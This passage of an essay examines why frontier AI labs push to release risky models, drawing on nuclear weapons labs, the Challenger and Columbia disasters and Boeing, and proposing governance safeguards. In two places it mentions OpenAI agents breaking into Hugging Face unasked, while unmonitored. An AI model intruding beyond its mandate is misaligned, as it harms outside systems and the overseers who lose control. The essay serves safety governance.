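Bengio gives the frankest account of how such a conflict can distort a person's judgement. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His is a rare first-hand description of the optimistic builder, but it is less useful for explaining the push for release because he had no product to launch. He wanted to continue his research, and might have felt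 the same if nobody had ever used it. He was also looking back after changing sides, when people tend to judge their old opinions harshly.

Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, while employees told Mills that executives were out of touch. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers. Executives may also be very worried but launch anyway because they think a rival would be worse. Staff who see only the launches would then wrongly conclude that executives are complacent.

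The signatories' job titles can't show how many builders are torn. Many are listed as "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean someone who trains models or someone who tests them for weaknesses. If the organisers could compare the share of pretraining staff who signed with the share of safety staff who did, the gap would roughly measure how much the two groups differ.

### Which explanations can be told apart?

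Money is the easiest motive to separate from the others, at least for individuals. It can't explain why Coxon left before he received his shares, or why Hubinger and Marks spoke out before the sale. Orders from above can't explain why De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking for a launch their managers opposed. Each explanation fails for somebody, but these cases involve too few people to show which explanation matters most across a whole lab.

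Executive ambition and rivalry are much harder to separate. If OpenAI's leaders chose the GPT-4o launch date to get ahead of Google, their ambition was to beat a rival. Investors add to this pressure, and staff who own shares may feel it too.

It is even harder to tell builders' wish to see their models used from a sincere belief in the benefits, because one person can have both and never have had to choose between them. The 2026 evidence suggests that many builders will ask for restraint if they are frightened enough, so their wish to see models used has limits. But it can't show how that wish affects their judgement of a model that frightens nobody.

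An enforced limit on every lab would be a good test of what drives release, because rivalry would then be a much weaker reason to hurry. If teams still asked for exceptions for their own models but did not support them for equally useful models from other labs, the most likely explanation would be the builders' own wish to release their work.

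## What do weapons laboratories, spaceflight and aviation show?

Frontier labs are young and keep most of their internal arguments private. Older industries have left better records of how technical staff behaved when something they had built might be too dangerous to use. After a crash, investigators can read staff memos and compel people to testify, and historians and anthropologists have had decades to interview other staff.

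### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told a government board on 13 April 1954, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after it works. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edited transcript, uses the quoted line as the heading for that part of his testimony.

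Oppenheimer's remark, often quoted as a confession about the atomic bomb, was also an explanation of why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and the rest of a government advisory committee opposed developing it. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that he had signed a statement saying it should never be produced. The 1949 design looked unlikely to work, but two years later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with a much better one, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. A clever solution seems to have weakened what had been partly a moral objection. However, he was testifying before a board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the complaints against him, so he had a reason to make his later support sound natural.

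Oppenheimer was describing the appeal of a good design, which isn't the same as wanting anyone to use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed something similar among his colleagues at Los Alamos. He had joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he tries to explain why others with the same motive stayed.

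The reason the scientists gave most often was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But Rotblat considered all these people a minority, and wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

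If he was right, few of the scientists were pushing for the bomb's use, and the project didn't need them to. Curiosity helped get the bomb built, and indifference left the decision about using it to the government. A frontier lab could release a dangerous model in the same way, if its researchers only wanted to know whether the model would work and its executives wanted to sell it. (Rotblat wrote some forty years later and relied partly on much later conversations, so this is one man's impression.)

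Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren's *Retrospective* in *Science*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure could hardly have influenced his colleagues, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. A few days later Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists advised the government that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. Chicago had largely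 finished its part by then, while Los Alamos was rushing to prepare for the July test. People may find it easier to question a project once their own work on it is over, though the two groups differed in other ways too.

A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July is a rare measure of what builders wanted. Only 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender. Another 37% preferred an experimental demonstration, and 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. Nearly all the scientists polled therefore wanted the world to see the bomb in some form, but with their country at war, they had many reasons for that besides pride.

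### What a nuclear test was worth at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson arrived in Livermore, California, in 1987. The city was home to one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. He spent two and a half years there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). His book, *Nuclear Rites*, describes scientists who were deeply convinced that their work was moral. Many were Christians, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists came for well-funded and relatively free research, without constantly writing grant proposals as they would at a university.

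In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson writes that Livermore's main product was nuclear tests. Factories elsewhere made the weapons. Designers competed to get their ideas onto the test schedule, and few succeeded. Those who did might work 70 or 80 hours a week as the test approached, and some reportedly slept on cots in their offices, according to an interview that Globeistan reposted as *Designed for death*. New designers learned their trade through tests, which also helped settle who ranked above whom.

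Nuclear weapons designers at Livermore are probably the best-documented case of technical staff whose standing depended on having their work tested. A test in the Nevada desert was enough, and nobody there needed their weapon to be used in a war to have a successful career. At a frontier AI lab, the closest equivalent to such a test may be a record benchmark score or heavy use of a model by colleagues.

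When pressure to ban nuclear tests grew in the 1980s, the laboratory argued that without testing it couldn't be sure ageing weapons would work. Only one person there, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. Testing stopped anyway in 1992. The following May, the energy secretary held a two-day meeting with the laboratories' directors and three physicists she had invited to argue against them. One director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. They got about $4.5 billion a year at first, and later more than $8 billion.

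Within a decade, Livermore went from insisting that nuclear tests were essential to insisting that they weren't, though Gusterson told MIT News that older scientists still thought bombs had to be exploded to test them. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the need for new designs. The new money also paid for giant lasers and supercomputers, which gave scientists other ways to train newcomers and earn respect. Their earlier belief in testing may have been sincere, but it depended partly on what the laboratory rewarded.

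The older scientists had a point. A senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of their own judgement. A former director of Livermore's largest laser predicted that it would produce more energy than it used by late 2012, but that didn't happen until December 2022. Builders without real-world feedback can become too optimistic about what they've made, which is an argument for iterative deployment.

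### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Unlike Oppenheimer's colleagues, who knew that a working bomb would be dangerous, most of the people who launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 thought it was safe. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick. The second ring was a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

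The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back almost nine years.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol kept the design, though Marshall engineer Leon Ray called that unacceptable |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | The damage went unmentioned at the top-level review before the next flight |
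| 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not seal as pressure rose | NASA stopped classing it as a reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Two first rings were damaged on one flight | Thiokol calculated that the damage was tolerable |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch yet, soot had passed a first ring and heat had reached the second | The shuttle flew again in April |
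| Mid-1985 | A second ring was damaged | Marshall imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

In 1984, for example, Thiokol estimated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA treated the difference of 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, as a safety margin. The designers had never expected gas to touch the rings at all, and engineers worked out how much damage was acceptable only after they found some.

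Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made the Challenger accident the standard example of normalisation of deviance. Her later chapter *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount warnings. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage was so frequent that it seemed normal for the shuttle. Each safe return also became a precedent for the next decision, and newcomers who found the practice strange learned that this was how NASA did things.

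The Challenger launch could go ahead without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues against assuming that managers who cause harm are "amoral calculators" who weighed the consequences and went ahead. She cites a study that found evidence of careful weighing in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, also argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joint and sincerely believed it was safe, partly because every full test firing had gone well. In terms of the earlier example with invented numbers, these managers were optimistic rather than eager.

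Production pressure made the optimism harder to correct. NASA had to meet its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. Vaughan writes that NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but wouldn't give up time and money to fully study a vague problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers couldn't easily notice the mistake because they relied on the project's own engineers for information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

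All of this could have happened even if nobody was attached to the boosters. Thiokol's staff rejected Ray's criticism for years, and pride may have made them slower to admit that the joint was badly designed. But a redesign would also have cost money and taken time, and they could point to good test results.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might drop to 18°F overnight. Rubber hardens in the cold, and they feared the rings would seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission published long extracts from their testimony about what they did next.

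At about 8:45 that evening they presented their case to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data didn't support the 53°F limit.

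Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

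The people who knew the seals best tried to stop the launch, and their managers overruled them. This counts against any simple account in which builders push for launches and managers restrain them. Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, but the managers who held it had a contract to protect. The commission concluded that they had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

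Normalisation affected the engineers too. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, despite the damage he had seen. He objected when the forecast was for colder weather than he had experience of. He also had much less to lose from a delay than an AI team that has never released a model. The shuttle had already flown 24 times, so Thiokol's engineers had seen their boosters used, and waiting for a warmer day wouldn't have changed that.

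Lund later explained why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. If the evidence points to a 20% chance of disaster, engineers will stop the launch if they must show that the risk is below 1%, but will have to let it go ahead if they must show that disaster is more likely than not.

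They might have made a stronger case with data they already had. NASA's side pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. That argument compared only flights with damage. The commission's table of all the earlier flights shows damage or heat marks at the joints between segments on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

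NASA had also raised the pressure of a leak test in early 1984, which seems to have made damage more common. But even among flights after that change, damage occurred on four out of four in the cold and two out of eleven in the warm. Engineers and managers shared this mistake, and better statistics might have helped more than greater courage.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, made roughly the comparison of risk estimates that is missing for frontier labs. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, so the engineers were far closer. The risk in 1986 was probably higher than that average, since NASA redesigned the joint afterwards. This is direct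 evidence that people who work on a machine can judge its dangers better than the people who run the programme, though it comes from only one programme and the engineers weren't a random sample.

### Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

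Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated the Columbia accident, found it strikingly similar to the Challenger accident. Engineers were again worried and wanted photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

After Challenger, NASA recorded problems more carefully and brought astronauts into management. But each centre's safety office still got its money from the programmes it was supposed to check, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff. Every safe flight also made the precautions look less necessary.

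### Pressure at Boeing

Commercial pressure is easier to see with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year.

In its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a company hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and trying to keep pilot training cheap. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, so managers had a financial reason to present the new software as a minor change.

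The committee also published results from a November 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who check the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey doesn't show who applied the pressure. Some may have come from colleagues who were proud of the plane and wanted it in the air, but the committee's evidence points mainly to costs and schedules. There is no comparable figure from a company without a disaster, so it's hard to say how unusual 39% is. The 29% may be more worrying, because a company can correct pressure it hears about. A frontier lab could ask its safety testers the same questions and publish the answers.

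At Boeing, as at Thiokol, some employees close to the work asked for more care. One asked in 2015 whether the software could go wrong if a single sensor failed, which is what happened. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because he thought exhausted workers were making mistakes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing defended the software to regulators by citing its good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Thiokol had made a similar argument, citing the Titan rocket's reliable joints even though Titan's single ring wasn't meant to take the main force of the gas. An AI lab argues the same way when it cites its last model's good behaviour as evidence about a more capable one. That evidence is worth something, but somebody has to check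 whether the differences between the two models matter.

### Can anyone measure a safety culture?

The idea of safety culture came from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group used the phrase in its first report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Its 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined the phrase as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority".

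Chernobyl was under heavy production pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe how the Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built quickly and officials played down the reactors' flaws. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a safety test for hours to keep supplying power to factories that had quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor had become. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group at first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design.

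Researchers usually study the related idea of safety climate, which they measure by asking employees how seriously their workplace takes safety. Clarke (2006), in *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, combined earlier studies and found only a weak link between climate and accidents. The link was reliable only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

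Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that accidents and injuries were more strongly linked to a work group's shared view of safety, or safety climate, than to one person's own view. The correlations were about −0.39 for groups and −0.14 for individuals, so groups with a better climate had fewer accidents and injuries. Squaring these figures shows that climate is associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents for groups and 2% for individuals. A lab that wants a useful warning should therefore compare whole teams rather than look for unhappy individuals.

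Whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries worsen the climate is less clear. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted future injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt may say that their employer neglects safety. The most reliable predictor of injuries was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, so a chief executive's behaviour may matter more than a training course.

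All of this research concerns fairly common injuries, and a company can be good at preventing falls but bad at preventing explosions. Managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to celebrate seven years without a serious injury on the day it blew up in 2010. Similarly, an AI lab could score very well on how rarely its chatbot gives offence while neglecting a rare and much worse failure.

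### Culture as something to install

The sociologist Susan Silbey has warned that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. Kroll and colleagues repeat her warning before recommending safety practices. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as legitimate, but it isn't enough to carry those actions out. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but this works only if the airline has already decided to accept a delay.

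NASA is an example of what Silbey had in mind. On 16 December 2003 it invited companies to bid to analyse its culture and remove the parts that harmed safety. Bids were due on 6 January, a deadline NASA extended by only ten days. It wanted data within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Vaughan notes the irony of rushing a programme meant to stop the agency from rushing. The winning company surveyed staff, 40% of whom responded, and proposed training managers to listen and engineers to speak up. When Vaughan wrote, the plan did not address the budgets and schedules that had made listening difficult.

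The Challenger case suggests that this kind of training wouldn't be enough, because Boisjoly and Thompson did speak up but lacked the authority to stop the launch. An independent engineering authority is one remedy.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies show many of the same symptoms. They describe firms that reward releases and growth, give safety reviewers no veto and treat good test scores as proof of safety. They also describe talk of an "AI race" that leaves little time to make a product stable. A company could have all of these conditions for production pressure even if it hired only people who were indifferent to launches.

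The failure of Silicon Valley Bank closely resembles how a lab might go wrong. A stress test by the bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank then changed core assumptions in the risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A lab that revises a safety threshold just as a model is about to cross it may have learned that the threshold was too strict, or it may be doing what the bank did. It helps if the people who want the model released aren't the ones who revise the threshold.

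Kroll and colleagues rely on past disasters and scattered examples from technology companies, and they don't measure how common these symptoms are at frontier labs. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think danger comes from how people, organisations and software interact. That describes the Boeing crashes well, but it explains the break-in at Hugging Face less completely, because OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's decisions about how to run its tests clearly mattered too.

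### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation regulators can count crashes per million flights. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier models, because labs have released few of them and may not know about, or disclose, every failure. Past performance is also a weaker guide to future performance than it is for aircraft, because each frontier model is a new system. The space shuttle's joints, by contrast, kept much the same design for 24 flights.

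Google already lets engineers delay launches when a product becomes unreliable, using what Kroll and colleagues describe as an "error budget". If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the company deliberately makes that difficult. The system works because anyone can count minutes of downtime. An AI lab can't set an acceptable monthly number of catastrophes, and it doesn't yet know which smaller failures predict them.

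Thiokol's engineers could also point to 53°F and say that anything colder was outside their experience. AI researchers have no agreed safe range. The capability levels in safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent, but each company sets its own and can change them. It would also be hard for an AI lab to adopt the engineers' rule against going beyond past experience. Every frontier model is more capable than the last, so a lab that followed the rule could never release one, but without it the lab's researchers would lack the best reason Boisjoly had for stopping.

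Some differences favour AI. A lab can test a model thousands of times before release without risking a crew, and can often withdraw it afterwards, whereas the shuttle's solid boosters couldn't be switched off once lit. But delay is usually more expensive for an AI lab. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, while a lab might have to wait months and lose customers to a rival.

Airlines and nuclear plants also face regulators with the power to shut them down. The FAA depended heavily on Boeing's own staff, but it could still ground every 737 MAX in the country. Officials can sometimes do something similar with AI, as the US government did when it restricted several models in the summer of 2026. But few regulators have both that power and the means to test a frontier model themselves. Those that must rely on a lab's own account of its model are in much the same position as NASA's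 senior reviewers were.

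## What can keep the wish to release from deciding the matter?

NASA's senior reviewers could stop a launch, but most of what they knew about the boosters came from the people responsible for flying them. A frontier lab could easily end up with a similar committee that can refuse a release but has no information of its own. Builders' wish to see a model used can affect what they believe about its risks, how hard they argue for its release, whether they threaten to leave and who joins the lab. No single safeguard prevents all of these effects. Most would also restrain an executive in a hurry, though, so a lab can try them without first determining how strong the builders' wish is.

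### Giving the decision to people who didn't build the model

After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with control of the shuttle's technical requirements and sole power to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, so a programme manager with a schedule to keep couldn't cut its budget. Under that arrangement, someone outside the shuttle programme would have had to approve each launch waiver that NASA's managers granted before Challenger.

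The main labs already give the final decision on release to people other than the model's builders, but those people have budgets and schedules of their own.

| Lab | Who decides on a release | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, normally after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can comment beforehand; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear afterwards |
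| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body, which reviews a safety case | Unclear |

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory group, the best score for such a committee among the 12 companies they assessed. But they noted that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group.

Taking the decision away from builders stops an eager builder from going ahead with a release despite knowing the risk, but there is only modest evidence that it leads to better decisions. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found only conditional support for changing the decision-maker. At Thiokol, the managers who overruled the engineers were under pressure to satisfy a customer. Giving the decision to someone independent of the builders helps little if that person is still under pressure to meet the schedule.

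OpenAI adopted a stricter procedure in autumn 2026, though only for training. On 28 September, the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI also announced that day that it was pausing training of its newest models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

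*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a procedure that starts before a team begins or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The team writes down why the run is safe. Another team member looks for holes in that argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

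The dissent report may matter more than the number of vetoes. If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it 94% of the time. But reviewers who all rely on the same document tend to miss the same flaws, so three may be little better than one. The dissent report's separate view of the risk also helps when the builder is too optimistic, because a new decision-maker who relied on the builder's assessment would repeat the mistake.

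OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A lab could use the same dissent report and vetoes for release decisions, where builders' wish to have users matters more.

### Do outsiders know enough to judge?

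Builders can fairly object that outsiders don't understand the model, since NASA's working engineers estimated the shuttle's risk far better than its managers did. But builders can also be badly wrong. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

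A lab can combine the builders' knowledge with the outsiders' neutrality by averaging their risk estimates. Suppose a model's true risk is 6%. Its builders know it well but are optimistic, so their estimates are 1.8 percentage points too low on average and vary by about 1 point. Outsiders are unbiased but know less, so their estimates vary by about 2 points. Each group's typical error is about 2 points. Averaging the two groups' estimates reduces the error to about 1.4 points, because it halves the builders' bias and cancels some of the random errors.

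This only works if outsiders can see enough to form their own view. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication rules are a useful addition, because none of the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. Still, assessors who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the lab.

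### Setting the criteria before the results are known

Builders are likely to grow more attached to a model as it nears completion, and by then they can easily explain away a result that falls just short. If the lab has already set its release criteria, somebody has to ask openly for an exception. That makes it harder to argue for a release after a bad result, or for a team to lower its standards without noticing.

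OpenAI's framework defined a Critical level of cyber capability before the company began to worry about Astra, the first model it judged to have reached that level. OpenAI added safeguards but still launched Astra within weeks, so the criterion seems to have affected how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did.

Companies can also rewrite their criteria. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. It had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Stelling and colleagues found other examples. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research no longer gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained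 its reasons at length.

A sensible rule would let a company tighten its criteria at any time but apply looser ones only to models it hasn't started training. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, soon after Astra came close to the Critical level. The changes it announced then, such as wider monitoring, made the framework stricter. Under this rule, outsiders wouldn't have to guess whether a later change was meant to help a particular model pass.

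The law gives companies a weak reason to keep their promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company that sells a frontier model. It also unintentionally encourages vague promises, because a promise to "consider" stopping is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop at a stated test score.

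Which document contains a promise may also matter. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice. That framework only partly overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, so the law may not enforce some of the promises in the older document.

A lab should also limit how many times a team can retake a test. If a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

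Criteria chosen in good faith can still measure the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model whose developers were worried about bias but used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Tests of frontier models also measure proxies for the harms people fear. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to. A team should therefore not release a model that fails any criterion, and may still withhold one that passes them all.

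### Protecting people who object

If a lab mostly hires people who want to ship, it needs to hear from the few who have doubts. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

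The act protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on more general employment law. This gap is unfortunate because builders often know a model best, and a warning from one of them is unusually strong evidence.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the union's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also covers contractors and former employees. But it protects only people who report breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous even when its developer has broken no law.

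Company policies can go further than the law. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with promising to protect staff from retaliation and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Anthropic also promises not to impose contracts that discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. A departing employee who risks losing shares by speaking out needs this last promise more than an anonymous form.

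Protecting people who object to a release takes up a lab's time, because some of the objections it investigates will be mistaken, and it makes leaks of sensitive details more likely. Protection also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, just as Thiokol's engineers could not stop the Challenger launch. OpenAI's rule that a training team must answer the dissent report is a modest improvement. Objections alone are sometimes enough to stop a release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

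### What the risk-culture scores cover

In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the 12 companies at 10% or lower for risk culture. The score is based on what a company's published framework contains, such as a commitment to risk training, safety drills or continual updates, and doesn't measure how staff behave. The researchers scored "speak-up culture", which includes whistleblowing procedures, separately.

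| Company | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 90% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

The scores make more sense as descriptions of the companies' documents than of their cultures, since it would be odd if G42's staff felt very free to report problems at a company with no risk culture at all. Anthropic earned its 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI earned the same for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A lab whose engineers regularly delayed launches could score 0% if its framework didn't mention the delays.

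The low scores still matter, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down. But a lab trying to understand its own culture would learn more from a staff survey like Boeing's, especially one that compared the teams that build models with the teams that test them.

### Rewarding work that stays inside the company

A lab can't easily change whether people enjoy having users, but it can stop rewarding them for launches. If promotion depends on good work whether or not the model ships, builders have less reason to argue for release or to leave when the lab decides against it. The lab might also attract more people who don't mind holding a model back.

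No frontier lab appears to have tested whether recognition for unreleased work weakens the wish to release. The best evidence comes from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which accepted an end to nuclear tests after new machines gave its scientists other ways to earn respect. A little recognition also kept students working in a study by Ariely and colleagues. Recognition for an unreleased model could include an internal prize, a paper about its methods where that is safe, or a named role in the next project.

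卜 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a training run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. This gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but possibly also a reason to understate any that happen. A lab can reduce that temptation by rewarding people who report problems early. Kroll and colleagues would go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan.

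Labs could also pay for accurate forecasts of things they can count, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. One common scoring method sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A builder who believes the chance is 6% gets the lowest penalty on average by saying 6%.

Shading the forecast costs the builder very little. Saying 2% instead of an honest 6% raises the average penalty by 0.04², or 0.0016. If each full point of penalty takes $100,000 off a bonus, the builder loses $160 on average. Even a small bonus for launching would outweigh that, so a lab would have to end launch bonuses first. Staff would still own shares that may rise in value after a successful launch.

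A lab that rewards work on withheld models is paying for models that may never bring in revenue. It should also avoid rewarding that work more than work on released models, or some people will build dangerous systems for the credit.

### Offering a safer form of use

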